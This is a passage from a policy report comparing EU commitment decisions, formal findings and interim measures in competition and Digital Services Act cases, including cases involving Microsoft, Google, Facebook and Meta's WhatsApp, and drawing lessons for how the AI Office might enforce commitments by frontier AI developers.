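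The explanation in these studies is more convincing than their numbers. A company cannot easily undo the sale of a business, whereas a promise to behave in a certain way needs checking for as long as it lasts. Almost anything a frontier developer might promise about safety would be behavioural. A few measures are closer to a structural remedy, such as moving a model's weights to computers with no internet connection, because an inspector could confirm the change in a single visit. Even these measures are easier to reverse than the sale of a business.

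A remedy's score also depended on how much the Commission wanted from it. If the aim was only to stop certain conduct, compliance alone made the remedy effective. For example, AB InBev had made it harder to import its cheaper Dutch beer into Belgium, partly by changing the labels, and labels in several languages addressed that directly. Getting rivals back into a market, as in the Microsoft case, is much harder. A modest commitment could therefore score better than an ambitious one that did more good.

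The scores also leave out effects beyond the case. Mastercard's remedy failed on both measures, yet Arenas credits the decision with helping make possible the EU's 2015 regulation on card fees, which applied to the whole industry. Formal findings are supposed to have this kind of influence, although in this case it took eight years and needed legislation.

Steppe and colleagues asked lawyers in private practice and in companies about commitment decisions and formal findings, and got very similar answers for both. Of those who replied, 65% considered commitment decisions effective at ending the conduct and its effects, and 67% considered formal findings effective at ending the conduct. Only 7% called commitments ineffective, compared with 12% for formal findings. These lawyers mostly represent companies under investigation, which often prefer to settle, so rivals and consumers might have answered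 differently. The Commission had also approved the list of people to interview.

Six of the lawyers described something like commitment drift, warning that behavioural commitments may become irrelevant if the market changes appreciably. Formal findings evidently can have the same problem. About 5% of those who commented on formal findings said that companies can easily get around them in dominance cases by switching to slightly different conduct, and about 6% saw a risk that such decisions become outdated because of delays.

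### Who checks compliance

The Commission has appointed monitoring trustees in about half of the purely behavioural commitment cases, in most of those with structural elements and in every structural case. It has not used one in an Article 7 case since its 2004 decision against Microsoft. The difference goes back to a September 2007 judgment in which the General Court upheld most of that decision but annulled the part on the trustee.

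The decision had required Microsoft to accept and pay for a trustee who could investigate on his own initiative or at the request of others, with access to the company's documents, premises, staff and source code. The judges accepted that the Commission may hire outside experts to advise it, but held that it could not give its legal powers of investigation to an independent person to use without its involvement and with no time limit. They also held that the Commission had no legal power to make a company pay for being supervised, because the Commission is responsible for checking compliance with its decisions.

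Commitments avoid both objections because the company itself offers to appoint the trustee, open its files and pay. This is an advantage of settling, because after a formal finding the Commission has to check compliance with its own staff and budget, or rely on complaints.

The judgment may matter less for AI. The AI Act provides for outside experts in evaluations, which answers part of the first objection. But an evaluation is limited, and appointing a trustee to follow every update for several years at the developer's expense would probably still require the developer's agreement.

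In 2020 the chipmaker Broadcom committed to remove certain clauses from its contracts. Ritz and colleagues describe a case, evidently this one, in which the company formally complied but the researchers could not verify how far or to what effect, because there was no trustee and all the key firms in the market refused to comment. Competitors and customers are supposed to give the Commission free information about breaches, but they may not want to criticise an important supplier. Companies that build products on a frontier model could be in the same position.

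The consortium recommends a trustee in every remedy case unless there are compelling reasons against it. It also wants the Commission to have the final say on who is appointed and to be able to replace a trustee quickly, for example over a suspected conflict of interest. Its 12 cases are too few to show how much trustees improve compliance. Simply comparing cases with and without trustees could even make trustees look harmful, because the Commission has most reason to insist on one where it expects trouble.

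A trustee can report a breach but cannot punish it. Steppe and colleagues found that the Commission had threatened daily penalties in ten decisions by the end of 2022 but had set a final amount in only one case, again Microsoft's. The Commission had ordered the right remedy, but according to Ritz and colleagues, the technical documents that Microsoft first supplied were incomplete and unusable for rivals, and meaningful compliance took years of legal battles.

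### How long each route takes

The best figures on duration come from Steppe and colleagues. They measured each case from the formal complaint or the first investigative step, such as an inspection or a request for information, whichever came earlier, to the day of the decision.

| Average years to a decision | Commitment decisions | Formal findings |
|---|---|---|
| All cases except cartels | 4.1 | 5.0 |
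| Abuse of dominance | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Agreements other than cartels | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Cases that began with a formal complaint | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Cases that the Commission began itself (formal findings include some cartels) | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Commitments saved about two and a half years in cases that began with a formal complaint, but only a few months in those that the Commission began on its own initiative. In cases about agreements between companies, the median durations were almost the same, at 3.8 years for commitments and 4.0 for formal findings. In abuse of dominance cases, the medians were 3.6 years for commitments and 5.6 for formal findings.

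Cooperation explains part of the small difference in duration between commitment decisions and formal findings about agreements. Formal findings in which the company cooperated took 3.9 years on average, slightly less than commitment decisions. Excluding them raises the average for formal findings about agreements from 4.6 to 5.4 years. The Commission can apparently reach a finding about as fast as a commitment decision if the company will admit the infringement. This has worked less well for abuse of dominance, where findings with cooperation took 5.1 years, about a year longer than commitment decisions.

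Cooperation makes a decision less useful as precedent, because a company that admits the infringement leaves the Commission with less to argue. Formal findings with cooperation average 37 pages, compared with 159 under the ordinary procedure and 31 for a typical commitment decision. Formal findings are therefore longer than commitment decisions, but Mariniello's comparison of the Rambus and Intel decisions exaggerated the difference.

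Settling early seems to save more time. In just over half of the commitment cases, the Commission never sent a statement of objections, and these cases took 3.6 years on average. When it had sent one, commitments took 4.6 years, not much less than a formal finding. By the time the Commission sends a statement, officials have already done much of the work that a settlement is meant to save.

Steppe and colleagues could not find a starting date for 12 of the 52 commitment decisions. If those cases took two years on average, the overall average for commitments would be 3.6 years instead of 4.1. If they took six years, the overall average would be 4.5, and commitments would lose about half of their speed advantage over formal findings.

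Ritz and colleagues give shorter durations from the consortium's study, 26 months for commitments and 45 for formal findings, but do not specify the date they count from. It may be the formal opening of proceedings, which often comes well after the first request for information. Steppe and colleagues considered that starting point, but Commission officials thought it did not reflect the true length of a case. As a measure of how long a settlement takes, the 26-month figure probably leaves out much of the investigation.

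None of these figures measures when a company changes its conduct. Some of the lawyers said that companies often stop the conduct after an inspection, long before any decision. In other cases the change comes long after the decision, as with Microsoft's technical documents. Appeals add uncertainty, mainly to formal findings. Companies challenged 60% of these findings in court, including those in cartel cases, while only 12% of commitment decisions were challenged, always by third parties. An appeal does not normally suspend the order, but it leaves unclear for years whether the order will be upheld.

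Four or five years would be far too long for a dispute about one version of an AI model. The AI Office may well be faster, since it does not have to define a market or analyse effects on competition, and its ordinary procedure is lighter. The quickest precedent in competition law is Broadcom, where the Commission ordered interim measures in 2019, just under a year after its first investigative step. By the end of 2022 that was the only such order under Regulation 1/2003. Many of the lawyers blamed the demanding legal test, which is stricter than the one for AI models.

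### Why a raw comparison can mislead

Commitments would look faster than formal findings if easier cases settled more often, even if settling itself saved no time. Suppose the Commission has five simple cases that each take three years and five hard ones that each take six, whichever tool it uses. If four simple cases and one hard case end in commitments, those five average 3.6 years, while the five that end in formal findings average 5.4.

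The two groups differ in ways that could matter. Because commitments are not available for cartels or other cases that call for a fine, the more serious infringements should tend to end in formal findings. Formal findings also involve more companies, an average of 9.1 per decision compared with 3.4 for commitment decisions. But cartels account for much of that gap, and Steppe and colleagues found no direct link between the number of companies and the length of a case.

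Failed negotiations distort the comparison further. If the Commission rejects a company's proposed commitments after a year of talks, that year counts towards the duration of the formal finding. The Google Shopping case took more than seven years, during which Google made several offers that did not lead to a settlement. Formal findings may therefore seem slow partly because of the time spent trying to settle.

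Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Mariniello thought the Commission is more tempted to settle when its legal theory is new, and those cases should be harder than average. If so, commitments save more time than the averages suggest. The available figures cannot show which effect is stronger.

The same problem affects comparisons of compliance. A company that offers a commitment has chosen terms it can accept, while one that receives a formal finding has often refused to change and may keep resisting. The better implementation of commitments may therefore be due more to the companies' attitudes than to the tool. If the Commission made a reluctant company settle, that company might comply as poorly as Mastercard did.

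A fairer test would compare similar cases that ended differently for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. The Samsung and Motorola decisions on phone patents are fairly close to such a pair. The consortium rated Motorola's remedy as fully effective but did not include Samsung's commitment in its sample. Researchers could also examine periods when the Commission was short of staff and settled cases it would otherwise have fought.

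This problem will be even worse for the AI Office because there are so few frontier developers. If the most cooperative developer settles and keeps its promises, and the least cooperative one fights and then evades the order, settlements will look successful. But the comparison would show little about whether the second developer would have kept a commitment.

### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

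The Commission is using this evidence to revise the 2003 rules. It began an evaluation in March 2022, consulted the public on possible changes from July to October 2025, and held a workshop that December, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. MLex reported that the Commission's proposal was due in the third quarter of 2026 and would go to the European Parliament for consultation late in the year. The Commission does not appear to have published the proposal by early December 2026.

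The law firm Paul, Weiss describes speed as the main aim in its account of the consultation, *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025). Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) covers the feedback from 73 companies, law firms, associations and others. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, thinks the push for faster commitments and interim measures, together with the other changes under discussion, could amount to a redesign of how cases are run.

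The consortium recommends encouraging commitments in appropriate cases and simplifying the formalities of the market test. Ritz and colleagues give publication and translation as examples. Simplifying these formalities would help only a little, because the minimum comment period is one month out of an average of 49 months. Shortening that period would also reduce outside scrutiny, which Article 93(3) of the AI Act already lacks.

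The consortium's proposals for formal findings could make a bigger difference. It wants the Commission to be able to charge companies for monitoring, market-test the remedies it imposes, and formalize its cooperation procedure. Formal findings would then have several of the practical advantages that commitments have now, so the Commission would have less reason to give up a ruling to get a well-designed remedy.

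In complex cases, the consortium would also let the Commission rule on the infringement first and decide on the remedy later. For a product that changes quickly, this could work better than either existing tool. Other companies would learn sooner what the law requires, and the Commission could design the remedy for the current version of the product. But the harm might continue in the meantime unless the Commission also ordered interim measures.

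## Case histories of commitments by technology companies

Microsoft broke a binding commitment for 14 months without noticing, and Facebook passed its outside privacy assessments while still sharing data that it had told users they could keep private. Google negotiated for more than two years without reaching a settlement. Microsoft's more recent commitments on Teams are better designed and have a monitoring trustee, but it is too early to tell whether they work. In 2026 the European Commission tried a faster tool on Meta: an order to restore rivals' access to WhatsApp during the investigation.

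### Microsoft's browser choice screen

Opera, a Norwegian browser maker, complained in 2007 that Microsoft was using Windows to spread its own browser, Internet Explorer. On 7 October 2009 Microsoft offered to show Windows users in Europe a "choice screen" from which they could install a competing browser. According to the European Commission's decision, the screen would display the five most widely used browsers, with seven more for users who scrolled sideways. The commitments would last five years, and either side could ask for a review after two. Microsoft also promised not to circumvent them by any means.

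Seventeen of the 19 respondents to the market test accepted the idea of a choice screen. Most disliked the plan to list browsers alphabetically by company, which would have put Microsoft in the middle of the top five, between Google and Mozilla. Microsoft switched to a random order. Some respondents also criticised the lack of monitoring, and Opera asked for an adequate monitoring and reporting mechanism. The final commitments required Microsoft to report regularly to the Commission but did not include a monitoring trustee.

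Microsoft's browser choice screen appeared in March 2010, and by November users had downloaded 84 million browsers through it. Rob Weir, a software engineer at IBM, showed early on that an error in Microsoft's code made the order of the browsers far from random, and Microsoft corrected it.

The next fault followed Microsoft's release of Service Pack 1, a routine update to Windows 7, in February 2011, and nobody caught it for over a year. Microsoft said in a public statement in July 2012 that its engineers had not adjusted the software that decided which computers should receive the choice screen. Computers that came with the update never got the screen. According to *Antitrust* (2013), the European Commission's press release on the fine, the breach lasted from May 2011 to July 2012 and affected 15 million users.

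Microsoft told the Commission in its December 2011 compliance report that it was meeting its commitments, and later said it had believed this. Its engineers had built a working system, but evidently nobody checked whether it still worked on new computers. Overall figures would not have caused much alarm, because Microsoft estimated that about 90% of the relevant computers had received the screen, but a breakdown by Windows version would have shown the failure at once.

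Microsoft said it discovered the error after the Commission passed on reports that some computers were not showing the screen. It began sending out a fix within days. Rivals had useful evidence all along, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published its figures only after Microsoft had explained the cause. In October 2012 it reported that its daily downloads through the screen had fallen by 63% before the fix and then more than doubled.

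In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about 1% of its worldwide turnover, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The maximum fine was 10%. MSPoweruser's *European Commission Imposes €561 Million Fine On Microsoft For Technical Error* reports that the Commission gave Microsoft credit for cooperating and that the company said it had strengthened its software development.

The Commission imposed the penalty only eight months after opening its investigation, because it did not have to prove that tying the browser to Windows had been illegal. The original settlement was also fairly quick, coming about two years after Opera's complaint. The case therefore supports the claim that commitments are fast and enforceable, provided somebody notices a breach.

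The Microsoft case offers much less evidence about whether the choice screen opened up the browser market. Internet Explorer was also losing users in the United States, where Microsoft showed no such screen. A missing screen is easy to detect, since anyone setting up a new computer can see that it is not there. But ordinary users would notice nothing unusual if a model update weakened a safeguard against helping with cyberattacks.

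### Google Shopping

Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained in November 2009 that Google demoted it in search results while promoting Google's own shopping service. The Commission opened formal proceedings a year later. In May 2012 Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, set out four concerns and invited Google to propose remedies within weeks. The Commission suspected that Google favoured its own specialised services, such as shopping and travel search, copied content from other sites, and restricted advertisers and website owners who wanted to use its competitors.

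Google's first formal offer, in April 2013, was to label its own specialised results and show links to three rivals nearby. Rivals replied in the market test that few users would click on such links. In October Google offered to make the links more prominent. Its third offer, in January 2014, would have displayed three rivals in much the same format as Google's own results. The commitment would have lasted five years under a monitoring trustee. It would also have covered future services and changes to the page layout, which would have offered some protection against its losing effect as Google's products changed.

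Almunia announced in February 2014 that he was satisfied with Google's offer. The complainants objected, mainly because shopping sites would have had to bid against each other for the three places. They argued that they would hand most of their profits to Google as a result. After reading their replies, Almunia told Google in September that he could not accept the offer.

In April 2015 his successor, Margrethe Vestager, sent Google a statement of objections that covered only shopping. In June 2017 the Commission found that Google had abused its dominance, fined it €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to treat rival shopping services the same as its own.

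A reasonable estimate is that the negotiations delayed the decision by two to three years, although some of the work done during the talks must have been useful later. The Commission took 26 months to get from its objections to the decision. At that pace, if it had sent the objections in May 2012 instead of inviting an offer, it would have reached a finding in the summer of 2014, three years earlier. But officials probably did not have a complete case in May 2012. They set out their concerns in a preliminary assessment only in March 2013, and objections at that point would have brought the decision forward by about two years.

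Accepting the third offer would also have saved about three years, since Google did not change its shopping results until September 2017. The offer covered travel, local search and the other concerns too. However, the commitments would have expired in 2019, and rivals would have had to pay for their places.

Google's rivals had helped to defeat an earlier proposal under which they would have bid for advertising space, but they ended up bidding for it anyway. The 2017 decision let Google choose how to comply, and Google set up its shopping service as a separate unit that competes with rivals in auctions for the same space. Several rivals complained that this was not equal treatment. After a long case, the remedy was not obviously better for them than the earlier proposal, except that Google's own service now had to bid too.

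The finding had other effects that a settlement could not have had. The Court of Justice upheld it in September 2024, so companies now have a ruling on when favouring their own services is illegal. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest online platforms, bans such favouring in rankings. Victims have also relied on the finding. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay the price-comparison site Idealo about €465 million, though the judgment was open to appeal.

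The complainants stopped the settlement after the commissioner responsible had endorsed it. Under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, which requires no consultation, an offer like Google's would probably have become binding in early 2014. That would have been quicker, but the Commission might never have heard the main argument against the offer.

### Facebook's consent order

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often ends cases with a consent order, the closest American equivalent of a commitment decision. The order binds the company without requiring it to admit that it broke the law. In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy, for example by saying they could share information only with friends when their friends' apps could also collect it. The resulting consent order became final in August 2012.

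Facebook promised not to misrepresent its privacy settings and to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than those settings allowed. It also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme, which an independent professional would assess every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid nothing, since the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but breaking the order would expose it to penalties.

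According to the FTC's later complaint, Facebook removed a warning about apps from its main privacy settings page within four months of its 2012 consent order. It announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to the data of users' friends, but gave existing apps another year and let some companies continue longer. The FTC alleged that Facebook did not fully stop this sharing until at least June 2018.

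A few hundred thousand people installed a personality quiz app on Facebook. Its developer collected data on up to 87 million users and passed much of it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this from press reports in December 2015. Yet the accounting firm PwC, which Facebook had hired as its assessor, concluded in its report covering February 2015 to February 2017 that the privacy controls were working effectively. The FTC opened a new investigation only after newspapers published the full story in March 2018.

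The design of the assessments helps explain why PwC's report was favourable. Assessors tested controls that Facebook itself designed, and could rely heavily on statements by its managers. They could confirm that Facebook had a procedure for reviewing apps without finding out what developers did with the data afterwards. The reports were also two years apart, a long time at a company that changed its product constantly. Although an outside firm carried them out, the assessments depended, like Microsoft's self-reporting, on the company to know where the problem was and to say so.

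Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty the FTC had obtained. A new order created a privacy committee on the company's board and required Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, to certify compliance. The FTC now had to approve the assessor, who could no longer rely mainly on managers' statements. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it did too little to change a business that profited from collecting data.

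The stronger assessments seem to have found more problems. In May 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions, citing gaps that the new assessor had identified in the privacy programme. Facebook's parent company, by then called Meta, disputed the proposal.

The case shows how much the penalty for a breach matters, since without the 2012 order the FTC would have had no basis for most of the $5 billion. The AI Act has almost the opposite arrangement, because the Commission can fine a provider for an original infringement, but its power to fine a provider for breaking a commitment on a model is uncertain. The Facebook case does not show how a court would have judged the company's conduct, because the 2019 case was also settled, or that a formal finding in 2012 would have worked better.

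### Microsoft Teams

The Commission's 2025 settlement over Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and video meetings, avoided several of these weaknesses. Slack, a maker of workplace messaging software, had complained in July 2020 that Microsoft was forcing Teams on customers by including it in Office suites. The Commission opened proceedings three years later.

Microsoft first tried to solve the problem on its own. From October 2023 it sold the suites without Teams to European business customers for €2 less per user per month. In its statement of objections of June 2024, the Commission called this insufficient. Microsoft then offered commitments and improved them after a market test, and they became binding in September 2025. The main ones were:

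- to sell the suites without Teams at a lower price, with a difference of roughly €1 to €8 per user per month depending on the suite
- to let customers with long-term licences switch to a version without Teams
- to give rivals the technical access they need to work with Microsoft's products, and let customers take their Teams messages elsewhere

The commitments last seven years, or ten for technical access and the transfer of messages. A monitoring trustee checks compliance and can mediate disputes with other companies. If mediation fails, the dispute can go to fast-track arbitration, so rivals do not have to wait for the Commission to reopen the case.

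The price difference corrects a mistake in the 2004 Windows remedy, under which the version without the media player cost as much as the full one. The market test also helped, because Microsoft widened the difference by half for some suites after hearing from customers and rivals.

There is little public evidence so far of how many customers have dropped Teams. The best indication of the remedy's strength is the earlier discount, which the Commission judged too weak after eight months. A larger price difference should have more effect, but a business may reasonably refuse to retrain everyone to save a few euros a month. Companies also choose a messaging program partly because their staff and clients already use it, and Teams had 320 million monthly users by late 2023.

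The settlement was also slow. It came more than five years after Slack's complaint, although customers could buy the suites without Teams after about three. If the remedy disappoints, the delay may be a bigger reason than its terms.

The commitments could also become outdated before they expire in 2032 and 2035, because they address the tying of only one product, Teams. Microsoft now sells an AI assistant, Copilot, that works across the same suites and can summarise meetings and draft messages. If customers start choosing meeting software by how well it works with such an assistant, the separate price of Teams could become almost irrelevant while the trustee continues to report full compliance.

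### The WhatsApp order

Interim measures let the Commission act during an investigation, based on prima facie evidence of a breach. It first used them under Regulation 1/2003 in the Broadcom case in 2019, and used them again in June 2026 in a case about AI assistants.

Many companies talk to their customers on WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. AI companies used it to offer their assistants, and OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*. On 15 October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, introduced a policy that banned general-purpose assistants from the interface. From 15 January 2026 only its own assistant, Meta AI, remained available.

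Meta changed its position as the case advanced. The dates come mainly from the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) and PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

| Step by the Commission | What Meta did next |
|---|---|
| Opened an investigation on 4 December 2025 | Enforced the ban from 15 January 2026 |
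| Sent objections in February 2026 | Readmitted rivals on 4 March, for a fee |
| Sent further objections on 15 April and held a hearing on 5 May | Suspended the fee for a month on 12 May and offered commitments |
| Ordered free access on 9 June | Appealed in August |

The Next Web's *Meta offers rival AI chatbots a limited free pass into WhatsApp* reports that the March fee was $0.0625 per message. For a user who received ten messages a day, the assistant's provider would owe Meta almost $19 a month, close to the price of a typical paid chatbot subscription. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, described this as replacing the ban with "pricing that has a similar effect", as quoted in European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach* (2026).

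Meta gained time to negotiate by suspending the fee. The Commission said the suspension created adequate conditions for discussing commitments but that the window was short, according to *Meta seeks to avoid EU fine with free WhatsApp access* (Foo, 2026). Meta offered rivals free access up to a certain number of messages and would charge them beyond it. Interested parties had until 18 May to comment, only days after Meta submitted the offer, according to *Meta offers AI rival chatbots limited free WhatsApp access* (Aaj TV, 2026).

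Two of the companies that had complained rejected the offer. The Interaction Company of California, which makes the assistant Poke, said the offer was far from resolving any of the concerns and urged the Commission to issue the order. The French startup Agentik objected that the charges would not apply to Meta's own assistant, which is true, though Meta AI does not use the interface.

The order of 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. The order will last until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026). Ribera argues that without the order, the market could tip towards Meta before the Commission finishes its work.

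Poke announced within two days that it would return to WhatsApp in Europe. ChatGPT followed on 13 July, but only in the European Economic Area, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Within weeks, the order had therefore changed what users could do. How much it has helped competition is still unclear, because there are no figures yet on how many people came back.

The Commission issued the order just over six months after opening the investigation and almost eight months after Meta announced the policy. This was faster than the average case, which takes four or five years, but slower than Broadcom, where the order came less than four months after the Commission opened proceedings. Rivals were shut out or faced the fee for nearly four months before Meta suspended it, long enough for an AI developer to release and replace a model.

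The remedy was unusually easy to design because Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing a few months earlier. The Commission did not need to invent a technical standard or predict how AI assistants would develop. An AI regulator could sometimes use the same kind of remedy, for instance by ordering a developer to restore a safeguard it had removed. But if a new model is dangerous in a new way, there may be no earlier arrangement to restore, and the regulator would have to keep the model off the market or design a safeguard itself.

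*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach". Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The order makes Meta forgo fees from these companies before anyone has proved an infringement, and Meta may struggle to recover them if the courts later side with it. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which draws on the full text published in October 2026, reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban.

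Meta filed its appeal at the General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The Commission risks having its decision suspended, as happened in an earlier case. In 2001, under the older competition rules, it ordered the data company IMS Health to license to rivals its method of dividing Germany into sales areas, and the EU court suspended the order within four months.

Interim measures also change the negotiations. While the ban was in force, every month of talks helped Meta and hurt its rivals. Now that access is free, Meta has the stronger reason to end the case. A settlement is still possible, and the two sides may not be very far apart. *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026) reports that Poke said it was open to "reasonable" charges and preferred a price per user to a price per message.

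However, the Commission is now under less pressure to finish. If it takes the full three years, the temporary order could outlast the dispute it was meant to keep open, and other companies would still have only a preliminary view of the law.

### Updates, evasion and badly chosen remedies

A product update caused the choice screen to go missing. Microsoft's promise still suited the market and clearly covered the new computers, but the company's software was still set up for an older version of Windows. Microsoft could have prevented this by installing each new version on a few computers before release and checking for the screen. A developer that promises to keep a safeguard in place could likewise run the same tests on every update and report the results for each version, because an average across all users can hide a complete failure in the newest model.

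Evasion means keeping the benefit of the old conduct by other means. Meta's fee is a good example, although Meta had made no binding promise at the time. Facebook's conduct is harder to classify. Leaving old apps connected for a year could be an ordinary delay in a large technical change. Letting selected companies keep their access for much longer looks more deliberate, and the FTC alleged that Facebook was more lenient with developers that brought it more money. Extra tests do little against evasion if the company chooses what to show the tester. Access to internal records, a large penalty and a ban on measures with an equivalent effect are more useful.

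A badly chosen remedy fails even if the company keeps its promises. Microsoft's version of Windows without the media player is the clearest case, and rivals feared that Google's auctions would be another. More monitoring would have documented the failure more accurately but not prevented it. The best protection is to have people who know the market examine the remedy before it becomes binding, or to test it first.

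All three problems can look the same from outside. Suppose a developer commits to filtering out requests for help with cyberattacks, and six months later researchers find that many still get through. If the failures began with a particular update, the update probably caused them. If they are concentrated among a few large customers whom the developer has quietly exempted, the developer is probably evading the commitment. If the filter failed just as often on the first day, it was the wrong remedy. To tell these apart, the regulator needs test results from the day the commitment took effect, which neither Microsoft's reports nor Facebook's assessments included.

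What the Commission can do also depends on why a commitment failed. Under competition law, it can fine a company for an accidental breach like Microsoft's as well as for deliberate evasion, but it has no clear remedy if the promise was too weak and the company has kept it and the facts have not changed. The AI Act's 2026 procedural rules provide a remedy for that case, at least in fining proceedings.

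## What happened in Digital Services Act cases

Since 2024 the Commission has accepted commitments four times under the DSA and issued three formal findings, which the DSA calls non-compliance decisions. After opening proceedings, the Commission took an average of 18 months to accept commitments and 24 months to issue formal findings, but one very quick settlement accounts for most of the difference. A company that receives a formal finding must also propose a plan to fix the problem, so negotiations can continue after a fine. There is very little public evidence so far on whether companies have kept their promises.

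The department that enforces the DSA also houses the AI Office, so its habits in these cases may carry over to AI.

### Seven decisions

Most of the dates below come from the European Commission's public list of its enforcement actions, last updated on 6 November 2026. The opening and closing dates for Meta come from The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

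| Company and subject | Outcome | Opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: rewards programme in TikTok Lite | Commitments | 22 April 2024 | None | 5 August 2024 | 3.5 |
| AliExpress: complaints, advertising, traders and other points | Commitments | 14 March 2024 | None on these points | 18 June 2025 | 15.1 |
| TikTok: advertising library | Commitments | 19 February 2024 | 15 May 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 21.5 |
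| Meta: reporting and complaint tools | Commitments | 30 April 2024 | 24 October 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 31.0 |
| Temu: risk assessment | Fine of €200 million | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 18.9 |
| X: transparency and data access | Fine of €120 million | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | 5 December 2025 | 23.6 |
| AliExpress: risk assessment and mitigation | Fine of €550 million | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | 20 July 2026 | 28.2 |

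Without TikTok Lite, the average time for commitments rises from 17.8 months to 22.5, almost the same as the 23.6 months for formal findings. Meta's settlement was the slowest of the seven decisions. Meta and the Commission took another 13 months to settle after the preliminary findings, even though Meta then knew exactly what the Commission objected to. The Commission fined Temu only 10 months after issuing preliminary findings against it.

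Both tools have been much faster under the DSA than in competition law, where they took about four and five years on average from the first investigative step. Counting from the first request for information would add only two to four months to the three DSA findings.

Seven decisions involving five companies cannot show that either tool is faster. The two American companies, Meta and X, waited an average of 27 months for a decision and the three Chinese-owned companies waited 17, a bigger gap than the one between commitments and formal findings. Politics may be part of the reason. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, attributes the slow pace of enforcement partly to tensions with the United States during trade negotiations.

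The averages also exclude unfinished cases. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in the proceedings it had opened in April 2024. In the three cases that have ended in formal findings, the fine came 10 to 17 months after the preliminary findings. If Meta is fined after a similar interval, its case will have lasted 41 to 48 months, and the average for formal findings will rise from 24 months to between 28 and 30.

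### Why TikTok Lite was so quick

TikTok Lite is a version of the app whose rewards programme gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings over the programme on 22 April 2024 and announced that day that it intended to impose interim measures. It was concerned that the rewards might be addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had launched them without the required risk assessment. TikTok suspended the programme on 24 April. In August it made a binding promise to withdraw the programme permanently in Europe (Chapman, 2025, *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*).

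TikTok stopped the conduct under the threat of interim measures, and the commitment decision made the result permanent. TikTok was also giving up a new feature its main business did not depend on. An AI developer might withdraw a new voice mode or shopping tool within days, but it would probably fight much harder over its main model.

### TikTok and X on the same day

The DSA requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable library of the advertisements they show. On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on its library and fined X for breaches that included failings in its own library. These are the two most similar cases that ended differently, and they took almost the same amount of time, 21.5 months for TikTok and 23.6 for X.

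TikTok promised to show each advertisement in its advertising library in full, as it appears in users' feeds and with the web addresses it links to, and to update the library more quickly, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Outsiders can check this fairly easily, for example by buying an advertisement on TikTok and seeing how soon it appears in the library and whether the link is right.

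After its fine, X had to draw up a plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. X has six months to carry it out, so improvements to its library may not be complete until January 2027, 13 months after the decision. TikTok had agreed its terms by December 2025 and could start work at once. The settlement therefore probably improved TikTok's library sooner, even though the two decisions came on the same day.

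However, TikTok may have been more willing to cooperate, which would explain both why it settled and why it didn't need more months to plan. If the Commission had persuaded X to settle, X might still have been slow.

### AliExpress received both kinds of decision

AliExpress, an online marketplace owned by China's Alibaba, settled part of its case and lost the rest. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) sets out the promises AliExpress made in June 2025 on six groups of concerns. They included clearer labels on advertisements, stronger identity checks on sellers and better access to data for researchers. AliExpress also promised to have a specialist firm look for "hidden links", fake listings through which sellers offer illegal goods, usually counterfeits.

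On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings on the broader question of whether AliExpress was doing enough about illegal products. Thirteen months later it fined the company €550 million, the largest DSA fine so far. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that AliExpress had overstated how well its detection systems worked and had not properly considered whether it had enough resources to monitor products. Sellers could also get around its checks by listing goods in the wrong category, according to Lewis Silkin (2026).

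The two parts of the AliExpress case involved the same company and began on the same date, so comparing them avoids some of the usual differences between cases. The settled part ended 13 months before the other. But the two sides had chosen which issues to settle, and they mostly chose those where it was clear what AliExpress had to do.

In *AliExpress case signals EU Commission openness to settlements, larger fine risks* (2026), Julia Tar of the news service MLex saw the case as a sign that the Commission is willing to settle parts of DSA investigations. Splitting a case gives the Commission quick improvements on the simpler points and a ruling on the harder one. The company benefits less, because it still faces a fine for the rest. AliExpress called its fine disproportionate. The Commission had already reduced it because the DSA was so new, so later offenders may pay more.

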